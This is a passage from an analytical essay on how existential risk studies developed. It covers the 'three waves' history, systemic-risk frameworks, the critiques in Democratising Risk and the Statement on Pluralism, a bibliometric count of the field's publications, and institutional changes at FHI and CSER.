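Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer who was then a doctoral student at University College London, asked why researchers neglect some of those paths. In *Sexy vs Unsexy catastrophic risks*, a 2018 conference talk at Cambridge, she distinguished "sexy" risks, which attract money and attention, from "unsexy" ones, which people play down or describe as something else (Kuhlemann 2019). Unsexy risks are complicated and develop slowly, which makes the danger harder for people to notice. Her chief example is overpopulation. The distinction explains how a serious risk could go unnoticed, but it doesn't show which neglected risks are serious,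 since people may also neglect a problem because it is less dangerous than its advocates think.

### One eruption, studied in two ways

Suppose a volcano causes a worldwide famine. Under the cause-by-cause approach, a researcher starts with the volcano and asks how often eruptions of that size occur, how much sunlight the debris would block, for how long, and how far harvests would fall. Each step from eruption to hunger suggests a remedy, such as better monitoring of volcanoes. The researcher will concentrate on the largest eruptions, those that throw out 1,000 cubic kilometres of material, because only they seem able to threaten everyone directly.

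A systems researcher studying a large volcanic eruption starts with the food supply. People are vulnerable because they depend on a few staple crops that need sunlight, and governments have invested little in alternatives. Exposure is the share of the world's farmland under the darkened sky. The outcome depends as much on how people respond as on the dust. When food prices jump, governments often restrict exports, which usually raises prices further. A smaller eruption could also do great damage if it struck a place where shipping routes, cables and other infrastructure are concentrated near volcanoes.

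The systems approach also helps identify remedies that work against several causes. Avin and colleagues point out that an asteroid, a super-eruption and a nuclear war could all block sunlight and starve people, so ways of producing food without photosynthesis would help in all three cases. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of blocked sunlight over a century is 1 in 1,000 from an asteroid, 2 in 1,000 from a volcano and 7 in 1,000 from a war, and that each would kill the same number of people. A perfect asteroid defence would prevent a tenth of the expected deaths, while a food programme that saved a third of the victims in each case would prevent a third.

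But that comparison requires estimating the probability of each hazard, so the two approaches complement each other here. Avin and colleagues acknowledge that a policy that helps against several risks isn't automatically a higher priority, because probability, effectiveness and cost also matter.

### Risk from the global system

In 2025, Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues went further in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, arguing that most global catastrophic risk arises within one "global system" of trade, politics, technology and culture. Nuclear weapons, climate change and advanced AI, unlike asteroids, come from within this system, largely because companies and states can gain from activities that endanger everyone. They suggest speaking of global catastrophic *risk* in the singular, to which many things contribute, instead of listing separate *risks*.

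They add two ideas to hazards and vulnerabilities. *Amplification* is the process by which a shock causes much more harm than its direct impact, as when a single ship blocked the Suez Canal in 2021 and cost billions of dollars in lost trade. *Latent risk* stays dormant until conditions change. If governments cooled the planet by spraying particles into the stratosphere and a war then stopped the spraying, temperatures would rise quickly. We have also burned most of the easily reached fossil fuels, which might matter only if civilisation collapsed and the survivors tried to industrialise again.

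Arnscheidt and colleagues think vulnerability has been growing because the world is more connected, less diverse and more dependent on technology. They illustrate the first trend with a hundred ladders leaning against a wall. If the ladders are tied together, each is less likely to fall, but if they do fall, they all fall together. The comparison is fair. Connection protects against small shocks and spreads large ones, so whether we are safer overall depends on how common each kind is. Arnscheidt and colleagues bring together a great deal of earlier research but do not measure this balance, and they say their framework is not a complete causal model.

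### "Democratising Risk"

The sharpest call for a different kind of field came from two people inside it, Carla Zoe Cremer, then at FHI, and Luke Kemp, then at CSER. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021), which they posted in December 2021, argues that a "techno-utopian approach" has dominated existential risk studies from the start. This approach combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism, the view that in at least some situations we may have to choose whatever would have the best expected effect on the distant future. Together, these beliefs imply that a technologically advanced future could be enormously valuable, that failing to reach it would be an existential catastrophe, and that we have an overwhelming duty to prevent that failure.

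Beard and Torres put transhumanism in the first wave and longtermism in the second. Cremer and Kemp treat the two as a single approach because they find the same picture of the future in both. They include Toby Ord, although his definition leaves humanity's potential open, because the last chapter of his book dwells admiringly on expansion into space. He also counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe, they add, but doesn't explain why. Ord wants humanity to make itself safe first and decide what its potential is later, in a "Long Reflection". But we can't tell whether our potential is safe until we have some idea what it is. Cremer and Kemp concede that almost nobody would choose to live in a nuclear winter, so this difficulty is much greater for disputed catastrophes, such as technological stagnation, than for extinction.

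Cremer and Kemp argue that the approach is undemocratic, partly because few people seem to share its premises. In one survey, only 23.6% of philosophers identified as consequentialists, and total utilitarians are a small part of that group. In a 2007 survey of World Transhumanist Association members, 90% of the 760 respondents were men. That survey describes people who joined a transhumanist organisation and, as Cremer and Kemp admit, doesn't measure how many other people would agree with its ideas. They also point out that billionaires supply much of the funding and that most researchers work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area.

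Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that none of this shows the approach is false. They argue that relying on one unusual moral view is risky when the subject affects everyone. They respond to the defence that scholars only explore ideas by arguing that these scholars seek influence and already have some. They cite the UN Secretary-General's use of the term "existential risks" in a major report and a reference to Ord by Boris Johnson, then the British prime minister.

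Cremer and Kemp think the approach could be dangerous because efforts to reduce a risk can themselves cause harm, which they call "response risk". Governments have often used emergencies to take powers and then kept them, and human extinction would be the greatest emergency. In the United States, the threat of nuclear war led to a system in which one person can order a launch. Bostrom's 2019 paper on vulnerable worlds describes a society in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, so that the authorities can stop anyone who is about to cause a catastrophe. Some readers take this as a thought experiment, but Cremer and Kemp reply that Bostrom published it in a policy journal with a list of policy implications and promoted it in a TED talk with over 2.5 million views. This is good evidence that he wanted policymakers to consider the idea, though they give no example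 of a government that acted on it.

Cremer and Kemp also argue that if failing to reach technological maturity is itself an existential catastrophe, we must either build dangerous technologies and watch everyone closely, or stop building them and count that as the catastrophe. They would avoid this choice by dropping that definition and taking bans and moratoriums seriously. They cite the 1976 treaty against using weather modification as a weapon, which seems to have curtailed research. This example counts against the claim that nobody can ever stop a technology, though it doesn't show that states would give up something far more profitable or powerful.

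Cremer and Kemp agree with the systems researchers on method. They think researchers should ask how much climate change raises the overall chance of extinction, and by what routes, rather than whether it is an existential risk. They suspect that researchers rank AI higher than climate change partly because nobody can rule out speculative stories about how AI might kill everyone. They wrote this in 2021, when there was far less evidence about advanced AI than there is now.

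Cremer and Kemp propose dividing the field's work into four separate inquiries:

- the ethics of human extinction;
- the ethics of different kinds of society, now and in the far future;
- the causes and probability of global catastrophes;
- the causes and probability of human extinction.

They also want researchers to state their assumptions openly and learn from risk assessment in fields such as climate science. They consider it most important to bring in people who think differently and to let ordinary citizens judge the field's policy recommendations, for example in deliberative assemblies. They defend assemblies partly as a way to reach more accurate judgments, citing models in which a diverse group solves problems better than a less diverse group of more capable people. They add that democracies prevent famines and fight fewer wars.

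Cremer and Kemp expect voters to oppose catastrophes that might kill them. This is reasonable for a war or a pandemic in the next few decades, but voters' interest in their own survival gives much less protection against harms that would arrive after they have all died. People who do not exist yet cannot attend an assembly, and longtermists think those are the people we neglect.

*Democratising Risk* complicates the case for a third wave. A year after Beard and Torres first circulated their history, Cremer and Kemp wrote that the newer frameworks had found little application and that there still seemed to be "no coherent alternative" to the techno-utopian approach. In May 2021 they counted 1,046 citations for Bostrom's 2002 and 2013 papers together, and 24 for Liu and colleagues' paper. Bostrom's papers had had far longer to collect citations, but the gap per paper per year is still roughly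 fivefold (about 39 against 8). An introductory note to the 2024 reprint of Liu and colleagues' paper calls their approach "now widely adopted", but its only examples are other chapters of the same anthology.

### The Statement on Pluralism

FHI and CSER held a joint workshop on pluralism in existential risk studies from 11 to 14 May 2023. Eighteen of the people who attended later signed a declaration, with Gideon Futerman of Oxford as its principal author. Futerman, Beard, Sandberg and colleagues (2023), in the *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies*, give four reasons for wanting several methods, values and definitions in the field at once:

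- Evidence is so sparse that nobody can make a decisive case for one approach, so the field should hedge its bets.
- People who disagree can reach ideas that none of them would have found alone.
- Reducing risk often takes political action, and a varied community can build broader coalitions.
- Nobody knows for certain which ethical views are right, and judgements about catastrophe depend on them.

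The first reason is persuasive, but uncertainty alone doesn't make every approach equally promising, so someone who hedges still has to decide which ones are worth pursuing.

The signatories want the wider community, rather than "a few actors and funders", to decide which approaches get support. They say the field neglects disciplines such as anthropology, archaeology and peace studies, and they want more people from outside the United States and northern Europe. They acknowledge that building such a community would take time and money, require influential people to give up some power, create more conflict, and slow agreement on priorities.

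The signatories' tone is much gentler than that of *Democratising Risk*, which they cite. They treat Bostrom's definition and the one based on expected value as legitimate starting points, alongside others. They also warn against settling on one view too early. Cremer and Kemp want a variety of approaches too, but *Democratising Risk* ends by asking the field to "converge on a trustworthy methodology". Advocates of pluralism therefore disagree about how much agreement the field should aim for.

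Someone also posted the text on the Effective Altruism Forum, where several readers objected. One complained that it praised diversity without setting any limit, and asked whether, if differences are a strength, the field should recruit more homophobes or more people who want China to invade Taiwan. A defender who identified as a co-author agreed that the field should exclude some views, and said that a more pluralist community would have to work out the boundary over time. The critic replied that everyone already thinks some kinds of diversity are good and others bad, so a call for more diversity is uninformative without criteria for which kinds to include. That seems right as a criticism of the slogan, but it has less force against the request for particular disciplines and regions.

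The same critic suspected that "diversity" meant a move to the political left, and that the aim was to fold effective altruism into the climate protest movement Extinction Rebellion. The defender called this a misreading, since the statement is about a research field and its signatories disagree about a great deal. The critic then argued, more persuasively, that effective altruists are a tiny share of the people trying to do good, most of whom already lean left, so making effective altruism more like the rest would reduce the variety of views in the world. This would be a serious objection to making every group resemble the others, but it doesn't establish how varied existential risk studies should be internally, particularly if its conclusions are meant to guide policy for everyone.

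Another reader asked which underrepresented ideas deserve a second look and which should stay underrepresented. The signatories answer only the first question. They don't say what a funder should stop supporting to pay for the new work, and they describe their own proposal as a rough sketch.

### Oxford and Cambridge

The dispute probably does not divide neatly between Bostrom's approach at FHI in Oxford and the third wave at CSER in Cambridge. One commenter under the *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies*, who described CSER's internal discussions apparently at first hand, thought outsiders had the wrong impression of the centre. The commenter wrote that the activist outlook outsiders associate with CSER is more common there than at similar organisations, but that it is "regularly rejected as a majority position" in full-group discussions, and much of CSER is indifferent to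 it or disagrees with it. The commenter added that louder dissenters can crowd out quieter ones. This is one person's account and includes no figures, but it is a good reason not to assume that the best-known critics at CSER speak for the whole centre.

Oxford researchers also differed in their approaches. FHI helped host the workshop, and four of the 18 signatories listed Oxford affiliations, while three listed Cambridge. Cremer had an FHI address when she co-wrote *Democratising Risk*. In 2020, three Oxford researchers, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, had already classified risks in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* by how a catastrophe starts, becomes global and reaches everyone, with a layer of defence at each stage. Sandberg signed the statement while at FHI and later co-wrote the 2025 article on systemic risk with Beard and Kemp.

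This evidence rules out a strict division but not a difference in emphasis. The signatories were a self-selected group from a single workshop on pluralism, and co-hosting an event is weak evidence of whom a centre hires or what it funds. Nine of the 12 people who wrote the 2025 article were at CSER, and both Kuhlemann and Liu and colleagues presented their ideas at its conferences. But Baum and Handoh developed theirs in Kyoto, and the University of Copenhagen lists the chapter by Liu and colleagues among its own research. CSER looks like the main meeting place for researchers who study whole systems, but much of the research came from elsewhere, including Oxford.

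## Checking the waves against retellings, publication counts and institutions

Beard and Torres chose the texts they based their history on. One way to check that history is to see whether people who retell it put the same things in the same waves.

### Where the boundaries move

In *Afterword*, the closing piece of the collection *The Era of Global Risk*, Beard (2023) retells the history in a few paragraphs. Beard says that first-wave researchers shared commitments to utilitarianism, transhumanism and Bayesian reasoning, whereas in the joint history Bayesian reasoning was a mark of the second wave. The second wave in the joint history also stood for effective altruism, longtermism and expected value. In 2023 Beard mentions none of these three when describing it, and writes instead of rapid growth, committed funders, new research centres and "a far weaker set of assumptions".

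Placing Bayesian reasoning earlier fits the evidence better, since Bostrom was already treating the probability of existential disaster as a subjective estimate in 2002. But the change removes one of the few differences between the first two waves. It is also odd to call the second wave a paradigm if its main features are that the field grew and its members agreed on less. Beard acknowledges that this view of the field's history is "by no means universally shared", and cites other versions by Moynihan and by Cremer and Kemp.

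*Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a bigger change, apparently by accident. Lalitha Sundaram and Lara Mani of CSER wrote this review for the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction and the International Science Council. They summarise Beard and Torres's three waves but assign Bostrom's work to the second, although Beard and Torres began the first with his 2002 paper. Sundaram and Mani seem to have counted the novelists and worried scientists of the prehistory as the first wave. This puts transhumanism in the same wave as effective altruism and longtermism. Cremer and Kemp had also combined these, but they argued for doing so.

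A third version has only two stages. Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025), in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, write that early researchers assessed each large hazard separately, and that later ones criticised this as too simple and began to study vulnerability, exposure and the links between systems. They think Toby Ord's *The Precipice* gives one of the clearest descriptions of the early approach. The book came out in 2020, two years after Liu and colleagues published their alternative, so the two stages overlap.

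All three retellings keep the contrast between studying single hazards and studying whole systems. They are much less consistent about the line between the first wave and the second, which Jehn and colleagues leave out. This suggests that the line matters less to people now working in the field than it did to Beard and Torres in 2020. It doesn't mean that transhumanists and effective altruists held the same values, because people can muddle a real distinction.

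The agreement about the third wave is also weaker evidence than it looks. Beard, Sundaram and Mani all worked at CSER and were describing the kind of research they do themselves. Jehn's co-authors include Sundaram and Luke Kemp, and Kemp also co-wrote *Democratising Risk*.

### How Jehn and colleagues counted the field

Jehn and colleagues also made the first systematic count of the field's publications. On 3 July 2024 they searched OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly work, and found 3,437 documents with "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk" in the title, the abstract or, where available, the full text. Many had nothing to do with the field, since people also write about existential risks to a patient or an industry. The team grouped the documents by their references, dropped those with little or no connection to the rest, and read titles and abstracts to remove groups on other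 subjects, which left 1,105 documents.

Their method of grouping is called bibliographic coupling. Two documents count as similar if they cite the same works, and a shared reference counts for less if many other documents cite it too. Suppose two papers have three references in common, and that documents in the dataset cite these works 2, 10 and 100 times. The strength of the link between the two papers is

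1/2 + 1/10 + 1/100 = 0.61

The least-cited reference contributes more than four-fifths of the total. The one with 100 citations, which might be Bostrom's 2002 paper, contributes 0.01. A widely cited founding text therefore has almost no effect on which group a paper joins. This makes sense for finding specialities, because two papers that both cite Bostrom may have little else in common. But it means we can't use the groups to work out how many researchers still rely on him.

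Jehn and colleagues identified ten clusters. Four are about particular sources of danger: AI, pandemics, new biotechnologies and climate change. The other six cover the field's foundations, transhumanism, governance, how people reason about risk, how to manage it, and food security after a disaster.

The literature grew from about 10 documents a year in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. Output dipped in 2020, when only the pandemics cluster grew, and Jehn and colleagues suspect that researchers had turned to COVID-19. The foundations and governance clusters dominated between 2000 and 2010. Since then, documents have been spread more evenly across the clusters, and each cluster's share has stayed fairly stable. The main exceptions are that governance has shrunk steadily, pandemics jumped in 2020, and the food security cluster began in 2015. Artificial intelligence usually makes up about a quarter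 of each year's publications.

Jehn and colleagues used citations and OpenAlex's relevance score to find the most prominent works. Bostrom's 2002 paper ranked among the highest, along with *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the 2008 collection he edited with Milan Ćirković, and Ord's *The Precipice*. Bostrom's book on AI, *Superintelligence* (2014), has more citations than any of them.

About 60% of the publications come from authors in the United States and the United Kingdom. Around 75% of authors are men, according to a program that guesses gender from first names, and the ten most prolific include no women. These figures support the complaint in the *Statement on Pluralism* that the field draws on too narrow a group of people.

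### More variety, but no replacement

If Beard and Torres are right, research should have become more varied, with more attention to vulnerability and whole systems. If the third wave also displaced Bostrom's approach, his works should have lost their central place, and the newer frameworks might have formed a separate literature.

Research has clearly become more varied. But Jehn and colleagues point out that other new fields have broadened in the same way, including research on degrowth, the idea that rich countries should deliberately shrink their economies. We would expect almost any field that grew fifteenfold to become more varied, with or without a change of paradigm.

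The timing doesn't match well either. The main change in the shares came around 2010, roughly when effective altruism took shape, and there was no comparable shift later in the decade, when most of the third wave's frameworks appeared. The early shares are also sensitive to single papers. One extra paper on governance moves that cluster's share by about ten percentage points in a year with 10 publications, but by less than one in a year with 150. The dominance of philosophy before 2010 may therefore reflect the interests of a handful of people.

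There is little sign that anything replaced Bostrom's framework. His works are still the most cited, and the newer classifications by Avin and colleagues and by Baum and Handoh fall in the foundations cluster with his 2002 and 2013 papers. Because the method gives so little weight to famous texts, these papers probably share some less famous references too. Seth Baum has also published more in that cluster than anyone else, so a critic of the older approach can be central to the literature without having displaced that approach.

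Citation counts favour older works, and authors also cite books they disagree with, as Cremer and Kemp do with Bostrom's. His counts show that researchers still have to address his work, but not that they share his values.

This result is compatible with the original history, since Beard and Torres said that no wave had replaced the one before. It fits less well with Beard's 2023 version, in which the newer paradigms are meant to offer "distinctive alternatives" to earlier work. Researchers may want such alternatives, but so far they have mostly added to the older literature.

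The food security cluster is an example of how the waves mix in practice. Its researchers ask how people could eat if the sky darkened or electricity grids failed around the world. Like Avin and colleagues, they look for remedies that would help in several disasters. But David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce, in one of the two papers on which most of the later work builds, compared emergency foods by cost-effectiveness, as an effective altruist would. Jehn and colleagues add that the field's foundational works directly inspired this research. A small group wrote most of it, and 85% of the cluster's authors are men, so the new subject matter did not bring in a more diverse set of people.

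Transhumanism hasn't disappeared either. Some authors in that cluster argue that biologically improving people's moral behaviour would make catastrophes less likely, while another argues that much longer lives could make them more likely by increasing the population. Jehn and colleagues warn that the cluster includes several irrelevant documents, so its size is a poor measure of how many transhumanists remain in the field.

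### What the counts leave out

Florian Jehn's search finds only work that mentions at least one of two phrases, so it missed a 2024 paper he co-wrote on growing seaweed for food after a nuclear war. The results have no cluster for nuclear war, although researchers have studied it since 1945, and very little on the collapse of ecosystems. This is a serious problem for testing the third wave, which is supposed to draw on disaster studies and environmental science, because a specialist in floods or famines can contribute to that work without ever writing "existential risk".

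The search also misses much of the second wave. Effective altruists publish a lot of their work as forum posts and reports, and AI safety researchers often use the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion. Academic catalogues include little of this work. We don't know whether the search misses more of the second wave or the third, so the counts could overstate either one relative to the other.

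Jehn and colleagues left roughly half of the documents out of the clusters because those documents had no connection to the main group. They checked them by hand and found some important ones, including *Democratising Risk* and *The Era of Global Risk*, the book that contains Beard's afterword. They attributed most of the missing connections to a lack of shared references, and some to errors in OpenAlex. An error seems more likely for *Democratising Risk*, since Cremer and Kemp cite many of the field's best-known works. Either way, keeping only documents that share references will tend to make a field look more continuous than it is.

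A more basic difficulty is that the clusters mostly reflect topics, which are not among the four criteria Beard and Torres use to tell the waves apart. A longtermist who estimates the probability of an AI catastrophe and a sociologist who studies how AI makes institutions fragile could easily end up in the same cluster. Their shared references don't show what either of them values, so finding that out would require reading the papers or surveying their authors.

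Kemp and Sundaram, who helped do the count, have both published criticism of the field, and Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism, funded the work. These interests seem unlikely to have biased the numbers in one direction, and Jehn and colleagues have published their code and data so that others can repeat the work.

Sundaram and Mani ran a simpler count, which they call "crude". In Scopus, a commercial database of academic work, they found 455 documents for "existential risk" and 131 for "global catastrophic risk" up to 2024. The numbers are much smaller than in OpenAlex, perhaps because OpenAlex could search many full texts. The pattern is similar, with rapid growth from about 2010 and 64.8% of publications from the United States and the United Kingdom. Other European countries account for 38.8%, South America for 3.4% and Africa for 1.1%. The shares total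 more than 100% because one paper can have authors in several places. Sundaram worked on both counts, so the second tests whether the results depend on the database more than whether they depend on the researchers.

Beard and Torres say that third-wave researchers often prefer "global catastrophic risk", but "existential risk" appears about three and a half times as often in Scopus. In Web of Science, another database, the counts are 244 for "existential risk" and 76 for "global catastrophic risk", a ratio of just over three. But these totals cover the whole period and include unrelated uses of "existential risk", so they could easily hide a recent change. Counting both terms year by year, with the unrelated uses removed, would be a much better test.

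### FHI and CSER after 2020

The clearest break with Bostrom's period is the closure of the Future of Humanity Institute on 16 April 2024, after 19 years. In its closing statement, the institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, to which it belonged. The faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising from 2020, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. Anders Sandberg described "a gradual suffocation by faculty bureaucracy" in the institute's final report, quoted in the Oxford Times.

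Both accounts come from FHI's side, and the closing statement does not explain why the faculty imposed the freeze, but the reasons it gives for the closure are administrative. The freeze also began before Cremer and Kemp published their criticism, so the closure should not be read as a verdict on Bostrom's ideas. According to the same statement, AI companies, government agencies, nonprofits and other academic centres now work on the questions FHI used to study. The institute also listed "systemic risk modeling" among its significant work, which is another reason not to identify it with the first wave alone.

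CSER survived, but its leadership changed several times. Matthew Connelly took up a five-year post as director in July 2023, which outside support helped CSER pay for, according to the Future of Life Institute's grant page *University of Cambridge*. Beard and Torres had listed that institute among the organisations that grew up with the second wave's money, so CSER, the third wave's main meeting place, still depended partly on older networks. Connelly soon left for Columbia University, and in late 2024 CSER advertised for a one-year replacement in its notice *Director (Fixed term)*. S. M. Amadae, a political scientist who studies nuclear war, became director in March 2025, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's page *Sonja Amadae*.

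By early 2026 CSER was recruiting again. The University of Cambridge advertised a post with three years of funding, *Assistant Professor in Global Risk and Resilience*. The advertisement lists systems modelling, complexity science and scenario exercises among the relevant skills, and also mentions disaster risk management, "global systems breakdown", international security and powerful future technologies. These skills and topics are very close to Beard and Torres's description of the third wave.

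The person appointed will teach on a new master's degree, also called Global Risk and Resilience, which the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) hopes will help define good research practice and train new researchers. Students imagine possible futures in an exercise that uses methods CSER developed, according to the centre's *Course Content*. CSER also offers a PhD of the same name.

These courses may matter more for the third wave than another framework would. Kuhn thought that scientists learn a paradigm largely in training, by working through the same textbooks and standard problems. Until recently, most people came to existential risk from philosophy, computer science or another established subject and brought its habits with them. A degree could give researchers a common set of methods for the first time. But a job advertisement and a course description are evidence only of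 what CSER intends, and it will take years to see whether its graduates' research differs from everyone else's.

CSER's latest public project shows that a centre can do several kinds of work at once. In May 2026 it launched a free textbook and course with the University of Helsinki, which the University of Cambridge's *Nuclear weapons are back in the headlines* describes. They cover a single hazard, nuclear weapons, and Amadae wants citizens to understand it so that they can demand more openness from their governments. This approach is much closer to that of the concerned scientists of the 1940s than to a general theory of vulnerable systems.

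Neither Beard in 2023 nor Sundaram and Mani in 2025 adds a wave after the third, and neither treats the growth of AI risk research as a separate development. Beard fits AI into the third wave by stressing how it interacts with human institutions. But a quarter of 150 publications is nearly 40 a year on AI, not counting researchers' forum posts or work by AI companies. If the people who do this work belong to existential risk studies, much of the field's recent growth has been in the study of one hazard, even though the third wave was supposed to correct the habit of focusing on single hazards.
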